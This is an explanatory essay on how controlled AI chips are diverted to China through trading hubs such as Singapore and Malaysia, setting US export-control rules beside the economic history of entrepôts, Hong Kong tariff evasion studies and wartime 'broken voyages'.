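# Re-export through trading hubs and the diversion of controlled AI chips: what the history of entrepôts implies for enforcement

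## What are entrepôts, re-exports and diversion, and which AI chips are controlled?

An entrepôt is a port or city where merchants bring goods in, store or trade them, and send them on to other countries. The word is French and also means a warehouse. Antwerp was a major entrepôt in the early modern period, and Singapore and Hong Kong grew through the same trade. The modern equivalent is usually called a hub, a country or port where much of the cargo arrives from abroad and is then shipped to other countries.

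Hubs matter to export control because a government that forbids sales to one country usually still allows sales to that country's neighbours. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of those chips still reach China through buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other places where importing goods to sell them abroad is an ordinary business. Officials call this diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a destination, user or use other than the authorised one. Diversion can also happen within a country, as when a data-centre owner in Kuala Lumpur sells licensed servers to an unapproved firm in the same city.

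### Two meanings of "re-export"

*Distinction between Exports and Re-exports / Imports and Re-imports*, a guidance page for the United Nations' trade database, UN Comtrade, defines re-exports as foreign goods that leave a country in the same state in which they entered. These goods count towards the country's exports. Thailand's National Statistical Office adds that the goods must first have appeared in the import statistics, and that sorting, cleaning or repacking them does not change their status.

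"Re-export" has a different meaning in US law. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), are the US rules on civilian goods with military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a re-export as any shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. The University of Washington's glossary entry *Reexports* gives both this meaning and the one used in US trade statistics, where a re-export leaves from the United States.

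Suppose a factory in Taiwan assembles a server around controlled chips and ships it to Malaysia. Under US law this is a re-export, but Taiwan's trade statistics count it as an ordinary export of a Taiwanese product. If the Malaysian buyer sends the server on to Thailand unopened, that shipment is a re-export in both the legal and the statistical sense. A sale to another Malaysian firm is not a re-export in either sense. Under the EAR it is a "transfer (in-country)", which covers any change of end user or end use within one foreign country, and trade statistics don't record the sale.

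Goods in transit cross a country without entering its market, and in transshipment handlers move them from one vessel or aircraft to another on the way. In the terms of the World Customs Organization's *Specific Annex E*, customs officers let such goods travel from an office of entry to an office of exit. Statisticians mostly leave them out, because the general rule in UN Comtrade's *Concepts and definitions of International Merchandise Trade Statistics* is to count goods that add to or subtract from a country's stock of material resources, and goods in transit do neither. Researchers who look for diversion in a hub's import and export figures will therefore miss whatever went through in transit.

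US law also disregards the stopover. BIS treats a shipment from California to Malaysia through Singapore as an export to Malaysia. Only the stated destination counts legally, and the transit point may have very few records of the shipment.

Many hubs also have free zones, where traders can hold or handle goods without the usual duties and with fewer customs formalities. WCO News, the World Customs Organization's magazine, quotes the standard definition from the Revised Kyoto Convention, an international agreement on customs procedure: goods in the zone count as outside the customs territory "insofar as import duties and taxes are concerned". *Free Trade Zones, Trans-shipment and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2025), from the wildlife-trade convention CITES, points out that the country's law still applies in the zone, although people often read the definition as if it did not. The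 zone remains part of the customs territory for every other purpose. In practice, though, customs officers often lack the authority to do much there. A controlled chip therefore has the same legal status inside a free zone as outside it, but is less likely to be inspected.

### One lawful order, five countries

Shipping papers name a consignee, the party that is to receive the goods, but that party may not be the one who uses them. BIS distinguishes an intermediate consignee, such as a bank or forwarding agent that helps with delivery, from the ultimate consignee, the principal party abroad who receives the item. The end user is the person who receives and ultimately uses the item, and the end use is what they do with it. In a simple sale, the ultimate consignee and the end user are the same firm.

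In a more complicated hypothetical sale, a German carmaker wants fifty AI servers for crash simulations. Its Singapore office, which handles purchasing for Asia, orders them from a server maker in Taiwan and pays the invoice. The servers go to a data-centre company near Osaka, which rents the carmaker space and power. On the way from Taipei, the airline moves them to another aircraft in Seoul. Engineers in Stuttgart then use the servers remotely.

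| Where one might look | Country found there |
|---|---|
| Server maker's sales by billing address | Singapore |
| Consignee on the air waybill, the document that travels with air freight | Japan |
| Taiwan's export statistics | Japan |
| South Korea's trade statistics | None: the goods were in transit |
| Destination under the EAR | Japan |
| Home of the end user | Germany |

Nothing here is improper. Companies buy through regional offices for reasons of tax, currency and staffing, and they put servers where power and space are available. The order comes close to one of the warning signs in BIS's *Know Your Customer Resources*, which is payment from a country other than the destination by a company with no apparent connection to the transaction. Here the connection is obvious, because the purchasing office belongs to the carmaker. If the buyer were instead a trading firm registered in Singapore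 six weeks ago, the shipping papers would look much the same, but the seller would have reason to ask questions.

### Why billing figures do not measure diversion

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, became the best-known case of this confusion. Fortune reported in 2025 that customers billed in Singapore generated about 18% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia and Singapore's government both said that goods shipped to Singapore accounted for about 1–2% of revenue. Even if all the goods shipped to Singapore were also billed there, roughly nine-tenths of the Singapore-billed goods went somewhere else.

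The missing $16 or $17 mostly reflects where companies keep their purchasing offices, so it doesn't measure how many chips are diverted to China. If the German carmaker had bought directly from Nvidia, its order would have widened the gap by the full price of fifty servers, all of them in Osaka. The gap doesn't set an upper limit on diversion either, because the Singapore figures leave out chips that a Malaysian firm orders, pays for and receives in Malaysia and then flies to Shenzhen.

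This evidence does not rule out diversion by Singapore's traders. Prosecutors there have charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the end users, in deals worth around $390 million. The 1–2% figure also comes from a company and a government that would both like it to be small. The revenue table does not show which buyers are honest purchasing offices and which are front companies, so finding diversion requires tracing particular servers.

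### What an AI accelerator is and why the United States controls it

An AI accelerator is a chip that does a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, consist largely of such arithmetic, so an accelerator trains and runs them far faster than an ordinary processor. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images. Nvidia dominates the market, and its American rival AMD also sells accelerators.

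In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS justifies controls by arguing that access to computing power lets a country train and run models that support military and intelligence work, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, targeted cyber-disruption and weaponised disinformation. The same rule exempts data centres that run commercial recommender systems for online shops and social media from its new limits on remote access. The exemption is sensible enough, but an accelerator that ranks videos can later train a military model, and inspecting it at a port would not reveal its intended use. Control therefore has to rest on who has the chip and where it is, which a long chain of traders tends to obscure.

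### How US law reaches a chip abroad

All items of US origin are subject to the EAR wherever they are. So are foreign-made goods in which controlled US parts exceed a set share of the value, which is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few under the heaviest embargoes. An Nvidia chip might meet neither test, because TSMC makes it in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule can still bring it under the EAR. Under BIS's version of the rule for advanced computing, a foreign-made chip of the controlled classes is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. The rule applies to chips bound for any destination.

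Not every sale of an item subject to the EAR needs a licence. For advanced AI chips, it depends on the destination and the buyer's nationality. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the current rules by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a destination licence, which applies whoever the buyer is, for countries in three of the EAR's country groups. The most relevant is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and the United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies.

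A licence is also required, anywhere in the world, when the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or its ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The carmaker's order for Osaka needs no licence, but the same fifty servers would need one if its parent company were headquartered in Shanghai.

These duties also bind foreign resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, quote the agencies' phrase for this, "the law follows the goods", and describe how enforcement is harder abroad. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign firm by itself, but a criminal case requires an indictment and usually an extradition. Tracing a chip through a foreign company's books may also be impractical without help from that company's government. BIS may also carry out end-use checks, which are inspections before licensing or after delivery to confirm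 that the user is real and the goods are in place. Its officers must act within the host country's law as far as possible, and the re-export may be legal there.

### "Knowledge" and red flags

Much of a seller's liability depends on what the seller knew. BIS defines knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is so. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. A sales manager who suspects that servers are going to Shenzhen and deliberately avoids asking has knowledge in this sense.

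BIS turns the definition into a procedure. The seller first looks for "red flags", circumstances that suggest an improper destination, user or use. Examples on the agency's list include:

- a customer with little or no business background, or one who is reluctant to discuss the end use
- a buyer who declines routine installation or training
- a freight forwarder as the final destination
- an abnormal shipping route
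- an advanced-computing order through a distributor when nobody can tell who will own or use the goods.

If there are no red flags, the seller may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. If a red flag appears, the seller must inquire. The sale can go ahead if the inquiry explains the flag. Otherwise, the seller should either drop the deal or report the facts to BIS. Firms must not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the final destination. The whole company can be treated as knowing what one employee knows.

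This standard is reasonable for catching careless sellers, but it is weaker against a competent diverter, who will present papers with no red flags. It also becomes less effective with each resale. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server makers such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from resellers, who get their stock from a few large distributors. The resellers are numerous, small and spread around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had knowledge that the reseller meant to divert them. The companies with the largest compliance departments may therefore be two or three sales removed from the end user.

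### The rules since 2022 and the licensed trade with China

BIS first imposed the chip controls in October 2022 and has since tightened them, with some reversals. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026. The US also loosened its policy towards China itself. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, and a BIS rule put this into effect on January 15, 2026.

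That rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. The first is a total processing performance of 21,000. This score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The second is a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory) of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's bandwidth is about 4,800.

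These sales must meet strict conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and that the total computing power of the chip model sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what US customers have received. The chips cannot go to military users. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States.

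The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) stresses that applications to re-export the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, so a trader in Malaysia gained nothing. To qualify, an H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States, incur a 25% tariff and leave again. American lawyers call that last step an export, while American statisticians call it a re-export if nobody has altered the chip.

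Little of this trade took place at first. In July 2026 the BIS chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then part of the obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and has restricted imports of the H200. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under case-by-case Chinese import licences (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

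Nvidia then stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 25 and said no further shipments were planned, without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. About 600,000 more were reportedly in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter China. That number is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either most of the stockpile is missing from that quarter's sales or the count is too high.

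The brief licensed trade has made diversion harder to detect. An H200 in a Chinese server room used to be strong evidence of diversion, but it may now have been exported under a licence. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, so one found there almost certainly arrived without a licence.

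## Why did traders use entrepôts, and how much of the trade was evasion?

Sending goods through an entrepôt adds dock labour, port and often warehouse charges, and the seller waits longer to be paid. Merchants have accepted these costs for centuries, mostly for lawful reasons, because the stop made shipping cheaper or led to a sale that would not otherwise have happened. Others used entrepôts to get around a tax or a ban. Economists have tried to separate the two motives, and some of the most detailed evidence comes from Hong Kong in the 1990s.

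### What the stop was worth to a merchant

The simplest advantage of an entrepôt was that traders could combine small orders into one cargo. The historian Jan Willem Veluwenkamp explains in *Afscheid van de stapelmarkt* ("Farewell to the Staple Market", 2003) that in much of early modern Europe, demand for imports was too small and too varied to justify direct supply. A dealer in a minor Baltic port might want ten casks of French wine, two sacks of pepper and a little sugar, which would never pay for three separate voyages. In Amsterdam the dealer could buy all three from merchants who had split up larger consignments, and load them on one ship. Container lines do something similar today. Small ships bring boxes from minor ports to a hub, where they are loaded onto a much larger vessel that carries each box more cheaply.

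Entrepôts also let traders who came in different seasons exchange goods. Trade at Singapore, which the East India Company opened in 1819 as a port without customs duties, depended on the monsoon winds. Junks from China arrived around the turn of the year, while Bugis traders from Sulawesi came in the autumn with produce from the islands. Merchants in the town bought goods from one fleet, kept them in warehouses and sold them to the other months later.

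Traders did much of this business on credit. European firms in Singapore let Chinese dealers take British cloth and pay once they had sold it or exchanged it for pepper and tin. Amsterdam founded an Exchange Bank in 1609, and 740 people held accounts there that year. The historian Clé Lesger, in *Repliek* (a 2003 reply to his reviewers), notes that lending and dealing in bills of exchange were still closely tied to the trade in goods, and specialised bankers came much later.

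Buyers and sellers also needed help to find each other. Feenstra and Hanson (2002), in *Intermediaries in Entrepôt Trade*, give the example of Li & Fung, a Hong Kong trading house with $2 billion of sales in 1998, offices in more than twenty countries and no factories. A foreign retailer approached the firm with a product in mind. In a simple deal, Li & Fung introduced the retailer to a suitable factory and perhaps checked the quality. In a complicated one, it bought the materials, planned production and supervised the work, using a network of about 7,500 independent plants. It charged a commission of 7–12%.

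A factory with shoddy goods has an incentive to say they are good, so quality checks are valuable to distant buyers. Feenstra and Hanson borrow a model of this problem from the economist Gary Biglaiser. In it, a middleman who trades constantly finds it worthwhile to learn how to inspect goods. He pays the price of good quality but inspects only some of what he buys, because inspection is expensive. He promises to take back any bad goods he misses, and buyers believe him because he would lose his reputation by breaking the promise.

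A trader who buys goods and resells them can choose the customer later. When Chinese goods entered Hong Kong for re-export, customs recorded where they came from but not where they were going, partly because the owner might not have decided. Resale also keeps the factory and the final buyer from learning each other's names and bypassing the trader next time. Feenstra and Hanson suggest that this helps to explain some of the roundabout routes documented by the economist Alwyn Young. He found that about half of Hong Kong's re-export trade in the 1990s doubled back, leaving at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the route it came in on, often for countries much nearer to the supplier than to Hong Kong.

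All this was practical only where goods could come and go cheaply. If a port charges duty on entry and refunds it on exit, a merchant has to pay first and later prove that the goods have left to get the money back. Singapore and Hong Kong charged no general import duty, so merchants avoided this for most goods. Cargo that only changed ships in Hong Kong did not clear customs.

An entrepôt therefore offered merchants six things:

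1. **Splitting and combining cargoes.** Large consignments become small lots, and small lots fill large ships.
2. **Storage.** Goods can wait for a ship, a season or a better price.
3. **Matching.** Traders bring buyers and sellers together and vouch for quality.
4. **Credit.** Dealers can take goods before they pay for them.
5. **Change of ownership.** A trader can resell goods to a customer whom the maker never meets.
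6. **Light formalities.** Goods enter and leave with little duty, paperwork or inspection.

A smuggler can make use of every one of them.

### The dispute over Amsterdam

Historians long treated storage as the essential service of an entrepôt. In their account, Amsterdam was a staple market (*stapelmarkt*), a central store for Europe's surpluses. Because trade was thin, transport slow and news unreliable, goods moved from local to regional markets and finally to Amsterdam. Merchants there bought surplus goods, stored them and sold them when another region ran short, which kept prices steady. Traders preferred such a market because prices elsewhere were too hard to predict.

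Lesger rejected this account in *Handel in Amsterdam ten tijde van de Opstand* ("Trade in Amsterdam at the Time of the Revolt", 2001). The staple-market theory requires buyers, sellers and goods to meet in one place, and he showed that they often didn't. Merchants in the Dutch Republic regularly bought salt in French ports and shipped it straight to the Baltic, a kind of voyage already familiar in the fifteenth century. In Amsterdam, they often traded from samples.

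Amsterdam had an unusual amount of news. Letters arrived from correspondents across Europe, publishers printed price lists, and merchants shared reports at the Exchange. Lesger argues that this information steadied prices. Grain sellers in another port who knew the Amsterdam price could refuse a much worse offer at home, because they could sell in Amsterdam instead.

Lesger also gave re-export a smaller role. He argued that most of Amsterdam's trade supplied Dutch households and industries or sold what they produced. Foreigners then came to buy there because the volume of this trade made dealing cheap.

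Veluwenkamp agrees that information mattered more than stocks of goods and that historians should give up the concept of the staple market. He disputes Lesger's explanation of Amsterdam's rapid growth around 1600. Dutch rebels against Spain had largely cut Antwerp off from overseas markets, and many of its people moved north. Lesger thinks the resulting concentration of news in Amsterdam set off the boom. Veluwenkamp replies that Antwerp was also well informed before 1585, and that its trade was already expanding. Direct trade with Asia and the Atlantic was the new development of the 1590s, and he attributes it mainly to the war. He also thinks Lesger underrates the intermediary trade, partly because Dutch merchants dominated international commerce even in goods that never passed through the Republic.

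Lesger conceded that politics mattered more than geography in the opening of trade with Asia and America, and that Antwerp's market had probably rested on information too. He also admitted that the line between home trade and re-export is blurred. In his book he classed the Dutch East India Company's spices as intermediary trade, although workers in the Republic sorted them and cleaned out the grit. Modern statisticians would also call them re-exports. But he maintained that Amsterdam after about 1590 was better informed than Antwerp had ever been. Previously, news from the Baltic had gone to Amsterdam and news from southern Europe to Antwerp. Now Amsterdam received both, along with direct reports from the colonies.

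A third historian, Oscar Gelderblom, argues in *Continuïteit en verandering in de handelsgeschiedenis van Amsterdam* that Lesger overstates the importance of the revolt. He traces the southern merchants' migration to ties between the two cities that had been growing since 1540.

The cause of the boom is still open, but Lesger and Veluwenkamp agree that an entrepôt's merchants could own, finance and direct goods that never came near its warehouses, and this is more useful for export control. An official who searched every warehouse in Amsterdam would not have found the French salt, just as an inspector in Singapore would not find the carmaker's servers in Osaka.

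### How much trade passes through hubs?

Ganapati, Wong and Ziv (2022), in *Entrepôt*, measured modern shipping directly by reconstructing the journeys of containers that reached the United States between April and October 2014. Signals from ships' transponders gave them the port calls of 4,986 container ships with over 90% of the world fleet's capacity. Because a ship's track does not show its cargo, they matched the tracks to American bills of lading, the documents that list each shipment's country of origin, port of loading and ship.

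Only 20% of the containers came without a stop in a third country. The other 80% usually made one or two such stops, and on average the route was 31% longer than the direct one. Shippers accept the detour because busy routes are cheaper, and the cargo these routes attract lowers their cost further. Ganapati and colleagues estimate that 10% more traffic on a typical route into the United States lowers its cost by about 1.7%.

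Each country's hub score was its share of container traffic minus the share of goods that originated there, so a country that handled far more than it sold scored highly. The top fifteen included Singapore, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which has the Suez Canal. Ninety-two percent of the indirect shipments passed through at least one of the fifteen.

Ganapati and colleagues kept the 80% figure in the 2024 journal version. It is easy to misread because it counts a container as indirect even if the container stays on board while the ship stops at a port such as Singapore. A follow-up study, *Transshipment Hubs, Trade, and Supply Chains* (Do, Ganapati and colleagues, 2025), counts a shipment only if it was loaded onto the US-bound ship in a country other than its origin.

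Using bills of lading for 2008–2017, they put the share at around 70%. But that figure is an average across countries, so Brunei counts as much as Germany, and landlocked Switzerland is automatically at 100%. Weighted by trade, the share is 40–45%. This is probably an underestimate, since the documents don't record any earlier change of ship, but it is a better guide than 80% to how much cargo changes ships in a third country. Both studies cover only sea containers bound for the United States, so neither includes air freight.

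Do and colleagues also found that when transshipment of a product through a country rises by 10%, that country's own imports of the product from the same origin are about 3% higher after three years and 4% higher after nine. This is probably because a firm already sending goods through a port can sell some of them there at little extra cost. A transshipment port may gradually become a market as well, which gives its government another reason to keep the cargo coming.

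### What Hong Kong's traders earned

A re-export usually requires a local trader, while a change of ship does not. Feenstra and Hanson measured how much Hong Kong traders added to the price of Chinese goods. Between 1988 and 1998, 53% of China's exports were re-exported through Hong Kong. The share peaked at 61% in 1993 and then fell, perhaps because regions further from Hong Kong were exporting more.

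Feenstra and Hanson compared the unit value (total value divided by quantity) of each category of goods when it entered Hong Kong and when it left. After subtracting customs, insurance and freight charges, they found an average markup of 24%. By 1998 these markups amounted to 12% of Hong Kong's gross domestic product, twice the contribution of its factories.

Unit values are a crude measure of price. Hong Kong's import records did not show which market the goods were meant for, so if the better shirts went to America, the markup on American sales would look too high. Feenstra and Hanson's attempt to correct for this made practically no difference. They also found many negative markups, even after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5%. Some of these may be errors in the records, but Biglaiser's model predicts some real losses, because a middleman who takes back bad goods has to sell them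 for less than he paid.

Much of the pattern in markups fits the idea that traders were paid for knowledge. Markups were higher on differentiated products, such as shoes and toys, whose quality is hard to judge from a description, and on goods that Chinese factories processed for foreign firms. But they were also higher on clothing and textiles under import quotas and on sales to countries with high corporate taxes. Feenstra and Hanson suspect that firms used their Hong Kong prices to shift income into a low-tax territory. If so, the 24% markup reflects some tax planning as well as payment for useful work.

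### Tariff evasion through Hong Kong

Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2007), in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, studied trade in the other direction, from the rest of the world into China. From 1996 to 2001, the period they examined, China charged the same tariff on a German machine whether it came directly or through Hong Kong, so the detour offered no legal saving on duty. If high-tariff goods still went through Hong Kong more often than low-tariff goods, evasion would be a likely reason.

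One anecdote comes from a 1997 US Department of Agriculture report that described "unofficial channels" for fresh fruit. Through these channels, a trader could get a 40-foot container from Hong Kong to a city in the Pearl River Delta for about $4,000 to $6,000, usually much less than the official route cost.

Their model weighs the gains and costs for a single trader. Let V be the value of a shipment and τ the tariff rate. A trader who evades the tariff saves τV and pays

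C + γτV + η.

C is a fixed cost, such as the trouble of finding a willing agent. The second term grows with the duty evaded, as a bribe might, and γ is less than 1, so it never uses up the whole saving. The last term, η, is a random cost that differs between traders. One may have a cousin in the customs service and another may be afraid of prison. A trader evades if the saving is at least as large as the cost, which means

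η ≤ (1 − γ)τV − C.

Suppose a shipment is worth $100,000, C is $3,000 and γ is 0.4. At a tariff of 10%, evasion saves $10,000 and costs $7,000 plus the random term η, so only traders with an η of $3,000 or less evade. At 30%, it saves $30,000 and costs $15,000 plus η, so traders with an η of up to $15,000 evade.

The share of trade that goes through Hong Kong to evade the tariff is then F((1 − γ)τV − C), where F gives the proportion of traders whose η falls below any given amount. If η is spread evenly over its range, that share rises in a straight line with the tariff. This gives an equation that Fisman and colleagues could estimate:

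indirect export rate = α + βτ + ε.

Here α is the share that would go through Hong Kong without any tariff, and ε covers everything else that affects a product's route. The model predicts that β is positive.

The share of exports going through Hong Kong is calculated for each product and year as re-exports to China through Hong Kong divided by the sum of those re-exports and direct exports to China. The re-exports come from Hong Kong's statistics and the direct exports from the records of 29 exporting countries. The data contain 27,577 observations on finely defined products, about 4,600 a year. Over the period, the average Chinese tariff fell from 23.6% to 15.8%, and the average share going through Hong Kong fell from 26% to 20%. Many other things changed in China in those years, so the argument depends on comparisons between products.

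Fisman and colleagues' preferred estimate compares products within the same broad industry and year. In it, each additional percentage point of tariff is associated with a 0.29-point increase in the indirect share of trade. At an average tariff of 19%, that amounts to 5.5 points. The average indirect share was 23%, so they conclude that evasion accounts for almost a quarter of indirect trade.

The other estimates are smaller. The last column below shows the result of the same arithmetic for each, using the sample averages of 18.8% for the tariff and 22.9% for the indirect share.

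| What is compared | Extra indirect trade per point of tariff | Implied share of indirect trade due to evasion |
|---|---|---|
| All products, allowing for the year | 0.25 points | 21% |
| Products in the same broad industry and year | 0.29 points | 23% |
| The same product from year to year | 0.11 points | 9% |
| The same product, change from 1996 to 2001 | 0.17 points | 14% |

If China put high tariffs on goods that need a middleman anyway, such as fashionable clothes, comparing different products would make honest middlemen look like evaders. Following the same product over time avoids this mistake by comparing each product only with itself. The link between tariffs and indirect trade is then weaker but still statistically significant.

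The smaller estimates may be too low, though, because China changed some tariffs mid-year and traders take time to alter their routes. Both make year-to-year comparisons noisier and can hide part of a real effect. The comparison of 1996 with 2001 is less affected, which may be why it gives a higher figure.

### How convincing is the evidence?

The most persuasive check uses tariff exemptions. China exempted nearly all shipments of some products from the tariff, so their importers had little to gain from evasion. In the tenth of products with the most exemptions, Fisman and colleagues found no significant link between the tariff and the use of Hong Kong. In the tenth with the fewest, the estimate was 0.44, well above the average. This difference is hard to explain if high-tariff goods went through Hong Kong only because its traders were good at handling them.

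They also separated standardised goods from differentiated ones. A trader's skill in judging quality adds little value for a standard chemical, yet the link also appeared for standardised goods, at 0.17 compared with 0.28 for differentiated goods. The difference was not statistically significant. The main estimate did not change when they controlled for the volume of trade in each product, a rough test of whether shipping costs explain the pattern.

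So some of the trade was very probably evasion, but the share is much less certain than "a quarter" suggests. Besides the estimates in the table, Fisman and colleagues fitted a curve in which each extra point of tariff has less effect as tariffs rise. Following that curve from the average tariff down to zero attributes nearly half of the indirect trade to evasion. The same data can therefore yield a tenth, a quarter or a half, depending on the comparison and the shape of the fitted line.

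The calculation also counts each product equally, regardless of value, so the result describes the average product, not a share of dollars. It leaves out smuggling that never entered the trade statistics. Fisman and colleagues suggest that traders may have turned to such smuggling when tariffs were very high, which would help explain the curve.

Tariffs were also a poor predictor of how much of any particular product went through Hong Kong. In the simplest version of the analysis, the tariff and the year together explain only 2% of the variation. An officer who searched high-tariff goods first would have searched mostly honest shipments.

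Hong Kong itself may have done nothing wrong. Fisman and colleagues say they do not question the integrity of its customs service, and their method depends on its records being accurate. Traders evaded the duty at the Chinese border, where some officials had to be corrupt or careless for the scheme to work. Hong Kong provided the agents who knew how to get goods across the border.

### The Singapore comparison

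*Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, an early draft by Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005), also tested for the link between Chinese tariffs and indirect trade in Singapore's statistics for 1999–2001, and found none. The estimate was 0.003, with a standard error of 0.011, compared with 0.276 for Hong Kong over the same products and years. The kind of goods did not seem to explain the difference, because products that often went through one port often went through the other as well. Fisman and colleagues attributed the difference to Singapore's reputation for low corruption, which might have put evaders off.

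The later versions, the 2007 working paper and the article that Fisman and colleagues published in 2008, omit the test without giving a reason. The problem may have been Singapore's data, which covered only three years and did not show where the goods had originally come from. Both later versions say that a lack of suitable data prevented a study of more countries, and they leave to future research whether evasion is worse where governance is weak.

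The absence of a link in Singapore is probably real, at least for those three years. The port carried only about 2% of this trade for the average product, so any effect would have been small. But if evasion had been proportionally as important there as in Hong Kong, the estimate should have been around 0.03, which is just outside the range consistent with the data.

The draft's explanation, that Singapore's government was cleaner, is weaker. If evaders cheated at the Chinese border, honest officials in Singapore would not have stopped them. Hong Kong had a land border with Guangdong, and its traders ran factories there and knew people on the other side. Singapore is more than 2,000 kilometres away. Distance and contacts could explain the result just as well as clean government, and a comparison of two ports cannot separate these explanations. The draft therefore does not show that a well-run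 hub is safe from diversion.

### Free zones and counterfeit goods

Tariff evasion depended on agents and a weak border, while counterfeiters benefit more from places where few officials inspect the goods. In a free zone they can repackage products, attach false labels and send them on with new papers, so that customs officers at the destination see the name of a respectable trading country instead of the place where the goods were made.

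In *Trade in Counterfeit Goods and Free Trade Zones* (2018), the OECD and the European Union Intellectual Property Office estimated each economy's counterfeit exports from customs seizures and compared them with its number of free trade zones. On average, one additional zone was associated with a 5.9% higher value of counterfeit exports.

This is evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show that opening a zone causes 5.9% more counterfeiting. Governments tend to build zones where trade is already heavy and ports are good, and both attract counterfeiters too. Comparisons between countries have a hard time accounting for all such factors. Counting zones also gives a small fenced yard the same weight as Jebel Ali, Dubai's enormous free zone.

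Seizures are also an imperfect basis for the estimate, because what customs officers find depends on where they search. If they distrust parcels from countries with many free zones, they will open more of them and find more fakes, making the zones look worse than they are. The figures also leave out counterfeits that nobody recognises.

Diverted chips would be harder to spot than most fakes because they are genuine products, with no errors in workmanship or branding to give them away.

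## How did governments at war try to stop re-export through neutral ports?

Naval officers who searched merchant ships in wartime had much the same difficulty as customs officers who look for diverted chips. They could not tell who would eventually consume sugar or lard by inspecting it, and even if the papers gave a lawful destination, the cargo might be sent on from there.

Under the laws of war, a country at war could use its navy to stop neutral ships at sea, search them and bring suspicious ones into port, where a prize court decided whether the captors could keep the ship or its cargo. Captors usually argued either that the cargo was contraband, meaning goods useful in war and bound for the enemy, or that the ship was breaking a blockade, in which warships closed the enemy's ports to all trade. Neither argument applied to goods that were really going to a neutral country, so traders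 who wanted to supply the enemy sent the goods to a neutral port first. From the 1790s to the 1940s, naval powers tried several ways of proving where such goods would end up.

### The broken voyage

When Britain and revolutionary France went to war in 1793, French merchant ships could no longer safely bring sugar and coffee home from the Caribbean. France opened its colonies to neutral ships, and Americans took over much of the trade. Britain objected under the Rule of 1756, a doctrine from the Seven Years' War that a trade closed to neutrals in peacetime stays closed to them in war. Britain then relaxed the rule to let Americans carry colonial produce to their own ports, but not directly from the colonies to Europe.

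American merchants responded by splitting the journey into what was called a "broken voyage". A ship took Spanish colonial sugar to Massachusetts, where the owner landed it and paid duty, and then carried it to Spain as an American export. The British Admiralty judge Sir William Scott accepted such a voyage in the case of the Polly in 1800. He declined to set a universal test of a genuine import, but was strongly inclined to think it enough that the owner had landed the goods and paid the duties, both of which a customs certificate could prove.

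According to American customs figures, re-exports grew from about $2 million in 1793 to $60 million in 1807, when they exceeded the country's exports of its own produce. Re-exports had fallen below $14 million in 1803, after Britain and France briefly made peace. Some of this trade broke no British rule, but the fall suggests that most of it depended on the war rather than on the ordinary advantages of an entrepôt.

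James Stephen's *War in Disguise* (1805) described how merchants replaced a ship's papers. Stephen was a British lawyer who wanted a crackdown, so his account is hostile to the merchants, but it is detailed. When a ship came in from an enemy colony, the owner's agents sent its papers ashore or destroyed them. They put new bills of lading, invoices and clearances on board to show that the cargo came from America. Sometimes they also replaced the whole crew, so that the new men could honestly swear to everything they knew if a British officer questioned them. The ship might sail again within 48 hours with the same cargo in the same hold.

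Owners also learned to insure the two halves of the voyage separately, with America as the destination in the first policy and the starting point in the second. This lowered the premium because the underwriters ran less risk of a seizure. Even the duty was largely a formality, because the owner could put the goods in a private warehouse and give a bond, a promise to pay the duty only if the goods stayed in the country. American officials would then certify that the duty had been "paid or secured", which was literally true.

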